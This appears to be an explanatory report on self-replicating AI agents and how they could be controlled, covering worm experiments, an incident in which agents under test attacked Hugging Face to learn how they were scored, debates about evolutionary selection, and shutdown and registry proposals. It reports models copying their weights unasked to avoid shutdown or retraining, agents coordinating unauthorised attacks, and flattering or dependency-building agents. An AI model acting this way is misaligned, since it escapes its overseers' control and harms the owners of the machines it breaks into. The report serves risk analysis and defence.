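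Copies can spread even with a low success rate if each one can keep trying. At 6% per attempt, a copy that tried 20 equally vulnerable machines would make 1.2 new copies on average, more than the one needed for growth.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how a worm would spread through an isolated network they built from 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The machines included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model and ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations.

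The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every 1.6 days. Early growth may have been faster, since the worm had fewer machines left to infect as the week went on.

Older worms exploited a fixed set of weaknesses, so owners could stop them by patching those weaknesses. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended.

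### File size and hardware

An agent's identity files upload in about a second, but a model's weights take much longer. Qwen3.5-122B's weights are about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, which a data centre can easily provide, and about 13 hours from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

Releasing weights openly makes this less of an obstacle. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, instead of sending its own. Hugging Face could in principle refuse suspicious downloads, but it would have to tell them apart from other users' downloads.

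The receiving machine also has to be powerful enough. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100 chips, and Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. Few servers reachable from the internet have such hardware. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread outside a laboratory is probably finding insecure servers that do. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside expert Watkins said that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate themselves.

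Not every machine has to run the model, however. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, only machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models, held the weights. Smaller machines ran the rest of the agent and sent their requests to a GPU machine that the worm had already taken over. A few GPU machines could therefore support many agents. The agents on the smaller machines would fail Pan and colleagues' test of self-replication, because they depended on another machine to keep running, but they would still count as copies under a rule that counts running agents.

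In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, looked at much cheaper hardware. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory for the whole model.

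The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The busy agent in the earlier example handled 10 million tokens a day. The boxes would need about 300 days to handle that many if they read as slowly as they wrote.

The number of cheap devices could partly make up for their slowness. BADBOX 2.0, the botnet of more than a million household devices, had enough of them for about 67,000 groups of 15. But the researchers' boxes were on one network, and boxes in separate homes would probably work together more slowly.

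Zhou and Freeman also tested whether an agent could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the task as finding the other machines, copying files to them and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Zhipu, reached all eight in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them.

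GLM-5.2 is too large for such devices. Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match it on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect that a model spreading through household devices might then double its number of copies every few days.

Smaller models can be unreliable at simple tasks. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a model with 1 billion parameters a list of three household devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was an informal test of one model, and it doesn't show what a model nine or 26 times as large could do.

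### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that Zhou and Freeman's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

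Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication under Pan and colleagues' definition. GLM-5.2, the model that directed the copying, ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small to run it. It installed other models on the devices but did not copy itself there.

Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged these limits. They called the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices were open to anyone, and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They warn that small models will soon be able to do the whole task. That forecast depends on past progress continuing, and an agent would also need to get into password-protected devices.

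The other experiments had weak targets too. Each of Air and colleagues' web applications had one simple flaw and none of the protective software companies normally use. The agent also didn't have to work out which machine to attack. Air and colleagues reply that hacking skills are improving separately and that their main contribution is to show what can follow a break-in. The hacking ability of GLM-5.3, which came out later, supports the first point. But it doesn't show that an agent could break into well-defended machines repeatedly, as it would have to do to keep spreading.

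In all four experiments, researchers told the agents to copy themselves or designed them to do so, so the success rates don't measure how often agents would do this on their own. Other tests give some evidence of that. Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task during which the systems could discover a plan to shut them down. In some trials, the system copied itself to another machine without being asked. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, whose training had included documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled test, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

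Researchers set up both situations to bring out this behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that no model had spontaneously tried to copy itself in the Institute's own tests. Models may therefore be able to copy themselves well before they regularly try to.

That tendency matters less if people release such agents deliberately. Watkins told Live Science that human attackers are a more immediate worry than AI systems acting alone. An adoption requirement would not stop such an attacker, who could adopt the first copy and let it spread to other machines without asking their owners.

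Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect such copying in principle, but note that companies working with AI often move large models for ordinary reasons. Each copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. But that median covers intrusions in general, and a worm that moves 119 gigabytes at a time might be easier to notice.

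To reduce the risk of misuse, Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped their worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats their experiment as stronger evidence of a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to operate unnoticed.

None of the four studies reports a model that copied its own weights onto a stranger's machine outside a test.

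### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

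METR's main findings include no case of a model copying its weights or starting another copy of itself. All 1,200 agents came from OpenAI's test runs. The group grew by recruiting existing agents, as more of them found the message board and as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

The event closest to replication was a handover. The agent that had started the message board passed its research to a second agent with the same task, which then coordinated much of the work. The second agent was already running when it found the board, so the handover transferred information without creating a new agent, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the second agent a "fresh, better-resourced successor".

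METR's findings don't rule out copying elsewhere. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR also says its data missed a small fraction of the agents' activity.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's report calls this "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents had no permission to attack, but OpenAI had authorised their launch. An adoption requirement would not have prevented the attack if one decision by OpenAI could cover thousands of agents. Requiring separate approval for each agent might have made such a large test impractical.

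OpenAI could still act against the agents' models because it held the weights. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never released. CyberInsider reports that OpenAI later quarantined that model's weights and paused its major training runs. If the agents had copied the weights to other machines, quarantining the original would not have stopped those copies.

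### Comparison with adopted copies

Agents that spread by moving their weights can multiply much faster than agents that people choose to install. The three copies in Air and colleagues' chain took an average of 54 minutes each. OpenClaw's star count, a rough measure of interest in adopting it, took about five months to double between February and August 2026. Even if the number of infected household devices doubled only every three days, it would grow from one to a million in about two months.

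Still, these copies spread more slowly than older worms, one of which doubled every 8.5 seconds. It takes time to work out how to break into each machine, send a large file and start a model. Defenders might have days or weeks to respond to a worm on household devices, but they would have to notice it first.

As with older worms, the ceiling on copies depends on the number of vulnerable machines, but each machine must also run a model or use one running on another infected machine. For models that need data-centre chips, this ceiling may currently be lower than the one for adopted copies, because few exposed servers are suitable. It will rise if smaller models become capable enough to spread through ordinary devices. Owners can lower it by securing their machines, but refusing to adopt an agent has no effect on it.

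These copies are also harder to withdraw than adopted copies that use a hosted model, because there is no account to close and no developer's server to switch off. Zhou and Freeman make the same point about household devices, which nobody controls centrally. Someone has to find each infected machine and clean or disconnect it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that defenders can still interrupt such a worm's spread by separating parts of a network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and fixing weaknesses. Taking a GPU machine offline could also disable the smaller machines that depend on it, unless they can reach another GPU machine.

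The Mirai botnet shrank from about 600,000 devices to 100,000 in three months, so a population of hijacked machines can decline even if nobody can switch it off. A worm that keeps finding new weaknesses might decline more slowly, because fixing the weaknesses it has already used would not keep it out.

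## Whether human control of copying stops selection for agents that spread

When agents copy themselves, the versions that leave the most copies become the most common. Among agents that take over machines, those would be the versions best at breaking in and staying hidden. Under an adoption requirement, a version could spread only if people accepted it. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of human choice would keep AI systems from evolving in dangerous directions.

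### What natural selection requires

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another, the differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents.

Agents can meet all three conditions because they can edit their identity files before passing them on. Even a small advantage can make a rare version common if the advantage lasts. Suppose each ordinary agent leads to 1.1 new agents per round of copying, while each agent of a rare version leads to 1.3. If the rare version starts as one agent in 10,000, it makes up half the population after about 55 rounds.

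Lewontin's conditions don't specify what causes the difference in success. They hold in a field where a farmer chooses which seed to sow and in a meadow where nobody does. People control the selection only if they decide which *variants* to copy, and an adoption requirement doesn't guarantee that. If Alice approves one copy of her agent BobClaw, and BobClaw rewrites its instructions before passing them on, Alice has approved a second agent whose instructions BobClaw chose.

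### The argument for complete control

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published the paper *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control.

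The argument's first premise is that AI systems may soon meet the conditions for evolution. Developers already improve prompts and models by making variants and keeping the best. One example in the paper is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a changed version, and tests the result.

The next premise is that evolution without human control tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system multiply at the expense of others. The evidence comes partly from Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied faster took over, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and then by parasites of those parasites, none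 of which Ray had designed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider breeder scenarios less dangerous, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. But they argue that breeding AI also puts control at risk. Farmers select cattle for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the animal or plant escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, thereby "closing the very gap that enables human control", in a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

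The last premise is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The paper therefore recommends central human control of AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

An adoption requirement would fall well short of this. It would restrict copying, but the paper also proposes reviewing the changes that copies inherit and testing routinely for deception. Control would also be decentralised if millions of adopters each made their own decisions. *Robot Evolution* had earlier proposed a form of central control in which robots would reproduce only in a few special centres. These centres could count the robots, test each new one and stop production altogether.

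### Dogs, cats and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people control reproduction. No AI model has produced its successor by competing in the wild. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so meek dogs are more likely to leave offspring. AI developers similarly have reasons to discard systems that deceive or disobey.

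Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. The outcome depends on what the breeders want. Some people breed dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Domestication also comes in degrees. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are often regarded as only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Agents would be in a similar position if each adopter had to give approval only once, because the first agent adopted would then determine how many descendants it had and what they were like. Requiring approval for each copy would be closer to dog breeding, provided the owner could see what had changed.

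The PNAS paper objects that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and even if its developer selected for docility, online platforms may select for engagement and criminals for hacking skill. Boudry replies that domestication has usually been decentralised. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and their different preferences led to different varieties. He thinks having many different selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. His reply is good where preferences differ, but weaker for traits that nearly everyone responds to, such as sweetness in food or praise in conversation.

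In response to the premise about cognitive ability, Boudry argues that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The example shows that greater ability doesn't always weaken control, but because a chess program can only choose moves, it reveals little about agents that can write programs and rent servers.

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a response from the original team on 2 July 2026. In the response, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

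People deciding whether to adopt an agent can miss rare failures when they try it out. For example, if a hypothetical agent fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, someone who tries it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. A million copies each doing ten tasks a day would fail this way about 100 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is a risk but says that farmers bred animals by their outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. Breeding also produced failures, though, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A farmer could stop planting such a variety, but it is harder to stop an agent that is already running on other people's computers.

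The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves. In one, by Pan and colleagues, systems copied themselves unasked after discovering a plan to shut them down. Müller and colleagues also describe an experiment by Air and colleagues as "unauthorized self-copying", although the researchers had instructed those agents to break in and install a copy. Boudry argues that today's models have no stake in being copied, because their future spread doesn't depend on whether they deceive anyone, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both sides would therefore forbid copying without human supervision, and they disagree mainly about how safe supervised copying is.

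### Competition between companies and armies

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that human choice is not enough to stop selection for agents that spread, because competition will push companies and armies to adopt the most effective agents and give them more and more autonomy. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicts that these agents will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". These traits can spread even if nobody wants them. If an agent that misleads customers sells more, a company that refuses to use it may lose business to one that does.

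Boudry and Friederich answer by pointing to the history of other dangerous technologies. Aviation became much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and courts award damages. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to critics' predictions. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than these technologies and that its developers understand it less well.

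Another difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. Passengers have a strong interest in avoiding crashes because they are on the plane, but an agent's adopter may profit from harm the agent does to others, such as customers it misleads. Requiring a willing adopter for each copy doesn't help when the adopter wants the harmful trait. Holding adopters liable for what their agents do would address the problem more directly by making such agents less profitable.

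### When partial control favours escape

An adoption requirement would almost certainly be imperfect, so the comparison with antibiotics matters. To test the comparison, suppose ordinary agents spread only by adoption, and each leads to 1.1 new agents per two-week round. A rare version spreads equally well by adoption but also tries to start two unadopted copies per round. The table shows how long the rare version would take to grow from one agent in 10,000 to half the population.

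| Unadopted copies blocked | New agents per agent of the rare version | Time to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | About 4 months |
| 90% | 1.3 | About 2 years |
| 99% | 1.12 | About 20 years |
| 90%, and people accept it half as often | 0.75 | Never |

In the middle two rows, selection favours escape, as the PNAS paper predicts, but stronger control greatly slows the process, giving people more time to find and remove the rare version. In the last row, control is still imperfect, but the rare version declines because people have learned to recognise it and often refuse it. Under partial control, selection therefore favours escape only if an agent gains more copies by escaping than it loses.

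Antibiotics are an extreme case because they kill or stop the growth of bacteria that aren't resistant. An adoption requirement still lets agents that obey it spread, so evading the rule gives an agent a smaller advantage than resistance gives a bacterium. A ban on all copying would be closer to an antibiotic, since only agents that broke it could spread.

Under the conditions in the last row, versions that hide what they do also have an advantage. An agent that concealed its unadopted copies from potential adopters would be back at 1.3. This supports the concern in the PNAS paper that selection leads to deception. The control therefore has to include ways of detecting unadopted copies.

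Whether such a version ever appears depends on how often agents change and how many there are. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* makes the same point about engineered bacteria that carry genes meant to kill them if they escape. According to *From domination to partnership*, even the best such safeguard tested in a laboratory fails in about one cell in 100 billion. Yet in the few large field releases, engineered bacteria declined or were absorbed into existing populations instead of spreading out of control.

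Imperfect containment therefore doesn't always lead to runaway spread. But the bacteria had to compete with wild microbes already adapted to the soil. Escaped agents would have no such rivals, though Boudry expects people to use well-behaved AI systems to hunt them down. Agents can also change much faster than bacteria. On Moltbook, some rewrote their own instructions within 48 hours.

Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that unadopted copies can keep increasing even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as a growing adopted population keeps producing them. This is a reason to watch the adopted population as well. For example, suppose each unadopted copy leads to 0.5 more, while one adopted agent in 1,000 starts an unadopted copy each round. If the adopted population grows by 10% per round, there will eventually be about one unadopted copy for every 600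 adopted agents, or nearly 17,000 when there are 10 million adopted agents. If the adopted population then stayed at 10 million, the number of unadopted copies would level off at 20,000, so in this case limiting adopted copies also limits unadopted ones.

Those unadopted copies would still be a risk. Cadotte compares them to a virus that spreads poorly among people but keeps jumping from animals, and each jump gives it another chance to adapt. He also shows that a population can exceed a limit on its average rate of unauthorised copying even if no agent changes its behaviour, because versions that break the rule more often may reproduce faster. Testing an agent before its release would not reveal this, so someone would have to keep testing its descendants.

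### What adopters select for

If an adoption requirement works, an agent's spread depends on how much it appeals to people. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares a self-improving agent to a student who studies only for one exam, because self-improvement keeps whatever scores higher. Under an adoption requirement, the equivalent of the exam is whether people accept an agent and keep it running.

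Requiring human adoption favours useful agents when people can judge an agent's work and are harmed by its mistakes. A shop owner whose agent orders the wrong stock will notice, lose money and probably warn other shop owners. An agent that is good at ordering stock will therefore get more adopters than one that is merely pleasant.

Agents that flatter have an advantage when their work is hard to judge, or when the person wanted a pleasant conversation. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument is weakest here, because it relies on people noticing the traits they don't want. Aggressive dogs left fewer offspring because their owners could see that they were aggressive. But someone whose agent praises her bad business plan may like the agent more for it, and may recommend it to friends before the business fails.

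An agent that makes its owner dependent on it can spread faster than a useful agent, even if a smaller share of people agree to adopt it. Suppose a useful agent finishes its job in a month, and its owner then removes it. During that month it reaches ten people, and 10% of them adopt a copy, so it leads to one new copy on average. Another agent makes its owner reluctant to manage without it and runs for three months. It also reaches ten people a month, and although only 5% of them adopt a copy, it leads to 1.5 new copies on average. Making adoptions expire would help little here, because people who felt dependent would renew.

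The PNAS paper raises the question of who controlled whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound. It also suggests that current language models can exploit people's desire for affection. Boudry thinks calling such products selfish is misleading. He compares an agent designed to keep people hooked to a cigarette, and attributes the harm to a company seeking profit.

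That is right when a company designed the trait, and regulators can then hold the company responsible. But selection can also produce traits that nobody designed. The chatbot personas that users spread through online posts may be an example.

Being appealing to people could also help an agent that escaped human control. A commenter on Boudry's essay noted, as reassurance, that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped agents might likewise stay docile for a while, but they might also stay good at winning affection, which could help them persuade people to give them money or a place to run.

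Additional tests could change which agents spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of each agent's lineage and carry out shutdown tests specified in advance. If agents had to pass such tests before adoption, people would choose only among those that passed. A test for flattery would be especially useful because adopters are bad at noticing it. The tests would have to change over time, though, since agents that merely learned to pass them would also spread.

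## Whether adopted copies can be withdrawn

Tests before adoption will miss some harmful agents, and others will become harmful later. Limiting new copies doesn't stop the ones already running, so someone has to stop those separately. Suppose ten million people each run one copy of an agent, and a regulator forbids all further adoptions. If 10% of the remaining copies stop each month because their owners lose interest, about 2.8 million will still be running a year later. If all ten million use one company's model, that company could stop them in a day.

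An adopted copy usually has a named owner and often a bill, which leads to a company that hosts the agent or runs its model. There may also be someone to hold liable. How much these help in withdrawing the copy depends on where the agent runs.

### Who can stop a copy

| Who acts | Agent on a developer's own service | OpenClaw agent that calls a commercial model | Agent with an open-weight model on its owner's machine |
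|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Deletes the agent | Stops the program | Stops the program |
| Model provider | Closes the account or shuts down the model | Refuses its requests, which works until it switches models | Can do nothing |
| Host | Usually the same company | Shuts down the rented server | There is none |
| Payment company | Blocks the card, so a paid service lapses | Blocks the card, so the server and model access lapse | Can do little |
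| Court | Orders the developer to act | Orders the owner, host or model provider to act | Orders the owner to act |

A developer has the most control over agents on its own service, but may not be able to withdraw them from only some users. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the company cut off all users because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The models went offline late on 12 June (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), and Anthropic later said in a notice that it would begin restoring access on 1 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic had verified people's nationality when they opened accounts, it could have suspended fewer of them, but it would have had to collect more personal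 data.

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that an ordinary host could easily shut down an agent on a rented server, but would first have to notice it among all the other programs that send requests to AI models. Payment companies can block a card fairly easily. Cryptocurrency is harder to cut off, because agents may be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. All this is easier when the agent has an identified owner, because investigators can ask her where it runs and how it pays. But if a model provider refuses the agent's requests, its identity files remain intact, so the owner can restart it with another model.

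The owner's name matters most when the agent runs on her own machine, because no company can stop it for her. A court could order her to switch it off, but courts would have to deal with such owners one at a time. Governments have occasionally acted on many private computers at once. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation that deleted the Qakbot botnet's malicious code from victims' computers. The botnet had infected more than 700,000 computers. Its victims had no reason to want the code, but people who had chosen their agents might object to having them deleted, and courts might be less willing to allow it.

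### Shutdown orders and liability

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after certain incidents, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

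The bill covers companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or something similar, if the model took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. This would include the largest developers' own services and the commercial models that many OpenClaw agents call. It would not include someone running an open-weight model at home, and the bill also exempts personal use. The number of copies is not by itself a ground for a shutdown order, and the bill does not require a named person for each agent.

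Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Congressman Ted Lieu's bill does say who would give the order. Deciding what to shut off is harder, because disabling a model stops every agent that uses it, including those doing useful work. The bill tells the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving essential operations to a backup. In August, Lieu (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year.

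Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, but experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. If an adopter isn't legally responsible for what her agent does on its own, knowing her name may not help a victim get compensation. Even if she is responsible, she may not be able to pay.

A single responsible person may also have more agents than she can supervise. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) describes a state's plan to require only one human for a business that AI sets up and runs. A court could summon that person, but she might know little about what each agent was doing.

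### Owners who forget or die

An owner can't stop an agent she has forgotten, and Alice might forget the one on her rented server. Chan and colleagues consider people who have many agents running in the background and rarely supervise them. If Alice dies while her card is still paying for the server, her family may see a small monthly charge without knowing what it is for, and may not have her passwords. An agent with its own income could keep running after the card stops working. An agent on a home computer may have no separate bill for anyone to notice.

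A register would show nothing wrong in any of these cases, because each copy has an adopter and someone is paying for it.

If adoptions expired, the requirement could stop copies as well as limit how many start, because each copy would stop unless its owner renewed the adoption. Suppose owners abandon 200,000 copies a month. With yearly renewal, an abandoned copy would run for an average of six months before its adoption expired, so about 1.2 million abandoned copies would be running at any time. Monthly renewal would reduce this to about 100,000.

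The model provider or host could enforce the expiry date, but nobody could reliably enforce it on the owner's machine, because she can change the software. Expiry would also stop some agents that people still need, such as one that reorders medicine for someone who misses the renewal notice while in hospital. Pausing an agent before deleting its files would make such mistakes easier to fix.

### Conficker after six years

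The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In early 2009, an industry group blocked most of the internet domains through which the worm's makers sent instructions, and the makers later abandoned the worm. Cleaning the infected computers still fell largely to their owners.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how quickly this happened in 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Infected computers kept trying to contact the worm's makers, and servers run by defenders recorded the attempts. As in the Mirai study, the researchers counted by the hour so that changes in computers' internet addresses would not inflate the total.

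Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in the slowest and by more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, almost a million computers worldwide were still infected. At 37% a year, that number would take another five years to fall to about 100,000.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that told internet providers about infected customers and helped those customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in these countries than in those without centres. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.54), though with so few centres to compare, the test could have missed a modest effect. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because its makers no longer controlled it.

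Most computers infected with Conficker were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which have their subscribers' names and bill them. An adoption requirement would supply much the same information about agents, but this information wasn't enough to get the infected computers cleaned quickly. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored notices and that other customers' computers were soon reinfected. The researchers also suggest that some infections may have been on forgotten devices.

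Agents might disappear faster than Conficker did. Conficker disabled Windows updates and blocked security websites, and its victims never chose to install it, whereas owners would have known about their agents at least when they adopted them. The Mirai botnet also shrank much faster than Conficker. Still, Conficker is a reason not to rely on owners to respond to notices. Asghari and colleagues recommend automatic updates and clean-ups, which work without the owner's attention. Automatic expiry would also remove agents without needing the owner's attention.

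### The takedown and return of Emotet

Police can disable a large botnet within days if its machines all depend on the same servers. The Emotet botnet was made up of computers infected by malware that spread through email attachments. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

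The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet since April 2020, mostly without their owners' knowledge. Police put their own file on Emotet's servers, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

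In April, the authorities also had Emotet uninstall itself from the infected computers. Emotet returned in November, less than ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emotet Returns* describes emails from the revived botnet that posed as replies in real conversations, probably using messages stolen from earlier victims.

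The Emotet takedown worked because infected computers regularly contacted servers that police could seize. Agents that use a hosted model similarly depend on servers, but agents running their own weights may not. Emotet returned because its operators still had the software and found another way to install it. Someone who keeps an agent's identity files could similarly restart it after a shutdown. An adoption requirement would help because the restarted agent would need a new adopter and providers could refuse to approve it, but not if the agent returned through hijacked machines, as Emotet did.

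### Identifiers and registers

Someone who notices a misbehaving agent has to know which agent it is and whom to contact. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that makes recommendations to its owner and begins to spam discussion forums without her knowledge. If the agent has an ID, each forum can block it and report it to the company running it. That company can see that the reports concern the same agent, shut it down and tell the owner. Without an ID, a forum could still cancel the agent's access, but the agent could move to other sites that don't recognise it. The scheme also depends on the company responding to reports.

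*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, adds a process called identity binding, which verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent. It compares this to linking a car to its driver through a licence plate and a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed, for example in a legal case. Chan and his co-authors leave open whether there should be a public or private registry of agent IDs. They also propose separate channels for agents, so that a website could shut out agents during an outbreak while people kept using it.

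These proposals are mostly untested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

Registration might reach only law-abiding people because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, users could choose a company that doesn't issue IDs or run agents themselves. They reply that services could require an ID. In one of their examples, an agent starts sub-agents to make scam calls, and the phone company won't connect a sub-agent without an ID that leads back to the original agent. An unregistered agent could still run, but it would have trouble doing anything that required a phone line, a payment or an account.

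This works only if services can recognise agents, because an agent that passes as a person won't be asked for an ID. People could also lend or steal IDs. Chan and colleagues would let services limit how fast unregistered agents can act, but they don't recommend excluding all such agents at this stage. These limits would reduce the damage without locking out everyone who runs an agent at home.

Registration could also create false confidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. If registering an agent is easy and makes people trust it, scammers will have a strong reason to register theirs.
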